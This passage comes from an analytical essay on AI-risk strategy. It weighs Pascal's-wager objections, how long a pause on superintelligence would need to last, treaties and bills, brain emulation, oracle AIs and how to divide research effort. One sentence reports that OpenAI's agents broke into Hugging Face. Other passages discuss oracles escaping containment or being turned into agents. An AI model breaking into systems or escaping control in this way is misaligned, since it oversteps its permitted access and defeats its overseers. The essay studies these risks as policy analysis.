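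She has three options. She can accept every exchange, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. She can refuse at some point, which they call timidity, but she would then be turning down a vastly larger reward to avoid a tiny extra risk. A threshold is one form of timidity. Finally, she can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Her preferences would then be intransitive, meaning A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

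Beckstead and Thomas don't choose between recklessness and timidity, and they find serious problems with both. Reckless people would give up any finite benefit for the slightest chance of an infinite one. Timid people have to let distant events affect their choices. For example, if the value of the universe has an upper limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty might have only trivial value because things went very well in remote galaxies long ago.

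Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that following expected value is the least bad choice. His term "fanaticism" means nearly the same thing as recklessness. He argues that people who reject it may need to know how well life went in ancient Egypt to decide what to do today. They may also choose the safe option when they know nothing about Egypt, even though they know they would prefer the long shot whatever they learned. These are good reasons not to reject a project just because its chance of success is small. They do not make anyone's estimate of that chance more accurate, so Szabo's and Karnofsky's objections still apply.

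### Are the stakes really astronomical?

Thorstad, who also criticised the shutdown theorems, attacks the other half of the multiplication. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he considers a world in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. If each century is worth one unit, the expected value of the future is

(1 − r) / r.

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive for four more centuries on average. Halving the risk in this century only would raise the chance of surviving it from 80% to 90%, and would raise the expected future from 4 centuries to 4.5. Removing this century's risk would add one century. So people who believe that the risk is high and will stay high cannot also claim that reducing it now has astronomical value.

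The answer changes if the danger will soon pass. If the risk after this century were one in a million per century, survivors could expect about a million centuries, and the same reduction from 20% to 10% would add an expected 100,000 centuries or so. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good enough reasons to expect such a fall in risk. Nesov's reason (section 8) was that a working friendly AI would make the world permanently safe. He may be right, since a superintelligence that served human good would try to prevent later disasters. Even a donor who gives such a fall only a 1 in 1,000 chance gets an expected gain of about 100 centuries, nearly all of it from that small chance. Thorstad's argument is therefore a reason to ignore the astronomical future only for people who are very sure that the danger will last or are willing to ignore small chances.

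### One person or the whole field

A 1% or 5% chance of success for the whole field is not small by ordinary standards. People insure their houses against fire, although far fewer than 1 in 100 burn down in a year. Doctors may give statins to 100 or more people to prevent one heart attack. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives examples of people acting sensibly on much smaller chances. Pilots train for engine failures, though they cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million and each pilot's training lowers that risk only slightly.

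One person's contribution to the theory can easily fall below a threshold that the whole field's contribution passes. The table uses the case from section 8 in which the field completes 20,000 researcher-years of work by the deadline.

| Work on the theory | Chance that it changes the outcome | Above Buffon's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher for a year | 1 in 410,000 | No |
| One researcher for 40 years | 1 in 10,300 | No |
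| Three researchers for 40 years | 1 in 3,400 | Yes |
| Everyone from now until the deadline | 1 in 30 | Yes |

If the threshold applied to each person separately, three researchers could each conclude that their life's work counted for nothing, even though their combined chance of success met the threshold. Kosonen (2023) makes this point in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* with an example in which an asteroid is about to hit the Earth and people have 100,000 cheap defences, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. Launching them all would succeed more than 99% of the time, but someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each defence would launch none.

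A commenter on the *Summary* objected that people can choose only their own actions, so it is unclear why a utilitarian should care about a group's probability. This is a problem for combining utilitarianism with a probability threshold. The easiest solution is to drop the threshold, so that even a chance of 1 in 410,000 counts in proportion to its size. Any threshold that is kept should apply to the group, because otherwise the answer depends on how people divide up the work. But the group's chance only shows that the work deserves consideration, and researchers deciding what to do still have to consider the marginal value of their own work.

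Yudkowsky also judges the effort as a whole, and he does not base the case for it on tiny probabilities. In *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy* (2009), he complained that people dismiss arguments about large payoffs without checking whether the probabilities are small. A later comment of his began *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. In it, he promised to disown a talk supporting his organisation if the talk gave friendly AI no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world, and wrote that he does not take up long-term projects at such low odds. He accepted that each extra dollar adds very little to the probability of success, as in any large project that either succeeds or fails, but he did not consider this a Pascal's wager.

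The talk multiplied four probabilities: 80% that AI arrives, 80% that it kills everyone without safeguards, 40% that people manage to build safeguards, and 30% that current work is the reason they succeed. The result is about 7.7%. A critic objected that the last figure should be the chance that people survive with this organisation and die without it, and that no donor could put that chance as high as 30%. The critic's version is the right one for a donor choosing between organisations, but it doesn't mean the whole effort has only a very small chance of success.

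The case for the work may not need astronomical stakes either. Suppose a bad outcome would kill all eight billion people now alive and a good one would save them. A 1 in 410,000 chance of making that difference then amounts to about 20,000 lives saved in expectation. If the deadline is further away and 100,000 researcher-years of work will be done before it, one researcher-year has a 1 in 2 million chance, which amounts to about 4,000 lives. Kosonen estimates that $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves 2.5 lives, so the $200,000 a researcher might cost for a year would save 50 if donated there instead.

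These figures could be far too high, since they depend on section 8's invented inputs. Kosonen's deliberately cautious estimate is that $10,000 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, which makes each dollar about 1,200 times less effective than the first figure implies. Counting only people alive today, $10,000 would then save 0.8 lives, fewer than the same money would save through the malaria charity. If future people are included, safety research does better than the charity as long as humanity lasts another 265 years. That is shorter than the four centuries in Thorstad's example and doesn't require humanity to settle the galaxies.

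For someone who is 99% sure that the problem has no solution, the whole field's chance of changing the outcome falls from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 3,000. That would pass Buffon's threshold but not Yudkowsky's. A researcher-year would be worth about 200 present lives with the early deadline and 40 with the later one, compared with 50 from the malaria charity. The choice then depends on the deadline and on how much they trust the estimates. If they are 99.9999% sure, the field's chance is about 1 in 30 million, and only the astronomical stakes could make the work look worthwhile.

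## What else should someone do who expects the theory to fail?

Someone who expects the theory to fail can still try to delay superintelligence, look for better researchers, or settle for AI systems that need less theory. MIRI, which worked on the theory for longer than almost anyone, chose to try for a delay.

### MIRI's turn to policy

Yudkowsky had earlier doubted that delay was worth seeking. When someone asked him in September 2021 whether public fear could slow AI research, he guessed that it might delay the research by three months to two years, and asked what good that would do if everyone still died. He also worried that officials would turn the public's fear into a reason to build the technology first.

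In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had changed course because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because politicians and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously since the release of ChatGPT than it had expected. It now wanted the major governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from careless or malicious users. If governments would not agree to that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. It thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

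MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the goal as halting AI development "for a very long time", long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward. MIRI did not want the halt to last forever, and wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change, arguing in a footnote to the update that the organisation was better at research than at public campaigning and should do technical work that regulators could use. One commenter thought MIRI had given up on the theory too early, because by their count only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and many of those shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to 19th-century physicists, who all took absolute rest for granted and so spent decades looking for the ether. This is a good argument for funding theorists who think differently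 from MIRI, but a weaker one for MIRI to continue, since by the commenter's own account MIRI's assumptions may be part of the problem.

Another commenter warned that if MIRI told everyone that alignment was very hard, and AI companies then appeared to make progress on it, people would stop listening to MIRI whether or not the progress was real.

### How long would a pause have to last?

Section 4 treated specifying human values as a problem that nobody has yet stated precisely, with a half-life of 117 years for stating it and another 117 for solving it. On those figures, a 50-year pause gives a 4% chance of finishing the values part, and an even chance would require a pause of about 280 years.

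A pause does not need to last for a fixed time, however. It needs to last longer than the research. Suppose there is a chance c each year that the pause breaks down and someone builds a superintelligence soon afterwards, and a chance r each year that researchers complete the step they are working on. They complete one step before the breakdown with probability r / (r + c), and both steps with probability

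(r / (r + c))².

A half-life of 117 years means that r is about 0.6%. The table shows the result for two invented breakdown rates.

| Chance each year that the pause breaks down | Values part finished first, at today's pace | Values part finished first, at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 73% |
| 5% | 1% | 29% |

A pause therefore helps the theory much more if something also speeds up the philosophical work. Otherwise, even a fairly durable pause would probably end before the theory was ready.

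For someone who thinks the theory is impossible, r is zero and so is every figure in the table. A pause that ends in superintelligence only postpones the danger, so they would need a permanent ban. If a ban has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it will last 100 years on average and have a 37% chance of surviving its first century. Such a ban would still be worth a lot to the people who live during it. To last much longer, it would have to become harder to break over time.

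A permanent ban would probably become easier to break over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a legal limit of 10^25 operations for training a system would have to fall to about 10^22 within ten years, and to 10^19 within 20, to keep stopping the same systems. A single good graphics card doing 10^14 operations a second could perform 10^19 in about 28 hours. The ban would therefore have to restrict research on better methods as well as large computers, and scientists and their governments would find that much harder to accept.

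People who expect the theory to come late and people who think safety is impossible can still support the same measure for now. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would end only with broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and controllably, and with strong public support. The first group can see this as a pause, while the second can see it as permanent because they expect the scientific condition never to be met. The two groups will disagree about whether to spend money on trying to meet that condition.

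### Treaties, bills and voluntary delays

In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft international agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would limit the computing power used to train AI systems, track the chips that provide it, and prohibit research leading towards superintelligence. The members would not trust one another, so much of the draft concerns how each could check the others' compliance.

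In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a similar proposal for the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would stop work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. The bill would also permanently ban AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, though Congress could later repeal the ban.

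Both versions are still in committee. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which improves the bill's prospects. But President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. His administration has rejected mandatory licensing of new models. According to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), when he and Xi Jinping agreed in September to warn each other of serious AI incidents, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two presidents agreed in November that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither agreement limits how capable a system may become, so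 they help a campaigner for a treaty mainly by showing that the two governments can agree on something about AI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In an essay of September 2026, he proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

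The new essay asks for laws that would let regulators block the training or use of dangerous models. It also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. During the wait, the company can still use a new model for safety research if it has found the model safe to use internally, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.

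Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver ought to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six of 90 days about 18 months. Even at ten times today's pace of research, the values part of the theory would have only about a 0.4% chance of being completed in 18 months. Waits of this length may help people find ordinary faults in a new model, but they are far too short for anyone who thinks safety needs a theory.

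Other critics doubt that the rules would work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot approve models case by case because nobody knows how to tell reliably which ones will be dangerous, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Official approval might then make dangerous work look safe. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked many of Amodei's proposals but noted that Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill, which contained none of them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside the company can check the delay it announced in training its next model, because outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see when training begins. Governments that signed a treaty would have the same difficulty checking on one another, and more reason to cheat.

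It is also unclear when governments should act. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for them to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. MIRI's off switch would let governments wait, which makes it easier to agree to, but it works only if they recognise the danger in time and can still act.

### Better researchers first

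During the forum debates Wei Dai wrote that the theory was so hard that nobody should try to build a friendly AI unless they were smarter than human or had a great deal of time to think. Whole brain emulation could give researchers that time by running their minds faster, and genetic or other enhancement might produce smarter researchers. The 2024 update reports that Yudkowsky and Soares have come to a similar view, that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability and should enhance human minds first.

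Soares thought this would also help regulators, because they could see fairly easily whether an emulation or an enhancement had worked but would find it very hard to judge when AI research had become safe to resume.

Nesov answered Wei Dai by treating the problem as a contest with two rounds. In the first, unaided humans try to finish the theory before anyone builds a dangerous AI. The second begins when emulation or enhancement arrives. Nesov accepted that the first round offers too little time, probably 50 to 80 years by his estimate. But the second round has two obstacles of its own. Humanity has to reach it before a catastrophe, and then a careful group has to stay ahead of everyone else, because careless groups will have the new researchers too. He saw no reason to think this more likely than solving the theory in the first round. The chance of success through the second round is

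chance of reaching it × chance that a careful group leads × chance that the group then succeeds.

If these are 20%, 10% and 90%, the result is 1.8%, almost the same as the 1.9% in section 6 for a theory arriving in time. Wei Dai thought careful groups would have a better chance in a race for emulation than in a race for AI. Raising the second figure to 50% increases the result to 9%.

Nesov added that the answer depends on how hard it is to build a dangerous AI. If it is easy, the world will probably never reach the second round, so people should put their effort into the first. If it is hard, the theory is likely to be hard too, and the second round matters more. The rapid progress of AI since then suggests that building a dangerous AI is easy.

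But Nesov's argument assumes a race. If a ban on superintelligence held throughout the second round, no careful group would need to lead, and dropping that factor raises the 1.8% to 18%. A ban would also make humanity more likely to reach the second round. Delay and better researchers are therefore worth much more together than apart, because the ban gives the researchers time and the researchers provide the speed-up that a pause needs, as the table above showed. Researchers in the second round could also use theory written now, and Nesov thought it might persuade them to hold off building AI.

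### How close are emulation and enhancement?

Emulation is a long way off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 another group published a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's. If the number of neurons researchers could map doubled every year, they would reach a whole human brain in about 19 years. An emulation also needs more than a wiring diagram. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and researchers were still trying to reproduce its behaviour on a computer four decades later.

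Partial success at brain emulation could be dangerous. Engineers may learn enough from brain scans to build a new kind of AI that works like a brain, but without any person's values, before anyone can copy a particular person's mind. Participants in the forum debates listed this among the main questions about emulation, and none of them had an answer.

Genetic enhancement is closer but slow. By 2025 companies were selling tests that rank embryos by predicted intelligence. The expected gain is only a few IQ points, because the predictions are weak and parents have few embryos to choose from. A child born in 2027 would not finish a doctorate until about 2055, and several of the forecasters in section 6 expect AI to overtake the best human researchers nearly 30 years before that. Editing the genes of living adults would avoid the wait, but nobody has shown that it can make a person more intelligent.

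Someone at MIRI questioned in 2013 whether researchers need more intelligence. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could work out the theory in 50 to 150 years if they tackled the right problems and were not racing anyone. If they failed, he thought the likely cause would be poor philosophical skill, and he was not convinced that this skill keeps improving with IQ above about 140. He also expected any good method of enhancing intelligence to spread quickly and speed up AI along with everything else. The exception he could imagine was a method with a side effect, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that only the most dedicated researchers would accept.

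A commenter replied that the important question is how often a team that believes it has finished the theory is right. In section 5's example of 1,000 candidate definitions of human good, an accepted definition had a 9% chance of being right. If smarter judges accepted only 0.1% of the wrong definitions instead of 1%, the chance would be 50%. So enhancement could be valuable even without producing new ideas, if it made people better at noticing errors. It is an open question whether it would help them notice philosophical errors, as section 5 also said of AI.

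### Question-answering systems and other limits

The theory would be less necessary if people built less ambitious machines. In 2012 Armstrong wrote that a friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time, and that he wanted the first powerful AIs to be "oracles", which only answer questions. He accepted that an oracle was less likely to be safe than a design that Yudkowsky and Bostrom both endorsed, but he thought developers were much more likely to have an oracle ready. He also thought people could experiment with it. There might be a period when everyone could see that superintelligence was possible, it had not yet killed anyone, and the oracle could help with the remaining research.

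Wei Dai objected that an oracle would be much easier to turn into a dangerous AI than into a friendly one. Its owners would still have to solve ethics, and he found it hard to see how the oracle would help with that. Meanwhile, as more people learned how to build oracles, somebody would fail to contain one or deliberately turn one into an agent that acts on its own initiative. He preferred to persuade developers not to build such systems at all, and to use much narrower programs for any experiments theorists needed.

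Nesov worried that safety rules for oracles would make developers think they had dealt with the problem. Armstrong answered that, in his experience, getting AI researchers to admit that there might be a safety issue was more than 90% of the battle.

Later events support Wei Dai. ChatGPT was close to an oracle when OpenAI released it in November 2022, since it could only reply to what people typed. Less than four years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Companies had given their question-answering systems tools and goals because customers would pay for agents, so nobody had to steal the technology or defeat a safeguard to turn oracles into agents. Armstrong was partly right too, because people have run many safety experiments on language models in the meantime. But that period was short, and companies also used it to make the systems more capable.

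Another proposal from 2013 would have given an AI the single goal of making a chosen group of people more intelligent. Designers would penalise any plan that left the AI smarter than the people, even temporarily. The AI would give little weight to the distant future, leaving it to the people. This would combine a limited machine with better researchers. However, designers would have to define intelligence precisely enough that the AI could not raise measured intelligence in a way nobody wanted, so the plan needs a small version of the missing theory.

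Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want society to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold. A machine slightly more intelligent than people may be much easier to check than one far beyond them, so this limit needs less theory. But it has the same weakness as the oracle, because a company that can build a system just below a threshold can probably build one just above it. The limit therefore needs much the same enforcement as a pause, though it may be easier to negotiate, since countries and companies would keep most of the benefits of AI.

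### Dividing the effort

Most pessimists are unsure which of these courses will work, so they need a way to divide people and money among them. In a simple model, each doubling of the effort on a course adds a fixed number of percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. The best division then gives each course effort in proportion to the points a doubling adds. If doubling the work on delay adds 1 point and doubling it on theory adds 0.1, delay should get ten times as many people. With any other split, moving someone from the overstaffed course to the understaffed one would raise the chance of a good outcome.

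The table applies this rule to invented figures. "Partial methods" are the practical safety techniques described in section 7. If superintelligence is near, a doubling adds 1 point each for delay and partial methods, and 0.05 points each for theory and better researchers. If superintelligence is decades away, a doubling adds 0.3 points each for delay and partial methods, and 0.2 points each for theory and better researchers.

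| Course | Superintelligence near | Near, and partial methods useless | Decades away | 75% chance near, 25% decades away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 48% | 91% | 30% | 45% |
| Partial methods | 48% | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Theory | 2% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Better researchers | 2% | 5% | 20% | 5% |

The second column is close to MIRI's view and shows why MIRI, after spending years on the theory, now puts policy first. Someone who agrees with Amodei that a halt is infeasible would put nothing into delay and nearly everything into partial methods. Someone certain that the theory is impossible would move the theory's share to the other courses, and would value better researchers only for what they could add to partial methods or to enforcing a ban.

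The model leaves out how the courses affect one another. If campaigners won a pause that looked likely to last 50 years, the figures for a distant deadline would apply. Many campaigners should then switch to theory or enhancement, because if nobody worked on these during the pause, the world would be no better prepared when it ended.

A small share can also mean more theorists than the field has now. In a field of 2,000, 5% is 100 theorists, several times the 10 to 20 whom the commenter on MIRI's update credited with original approaches. Once the shares are about right, an extra person of average ability adds the same amount on any course, so people should choose based on what they do well. A logician with no gift for politics should probably stay with the theory.
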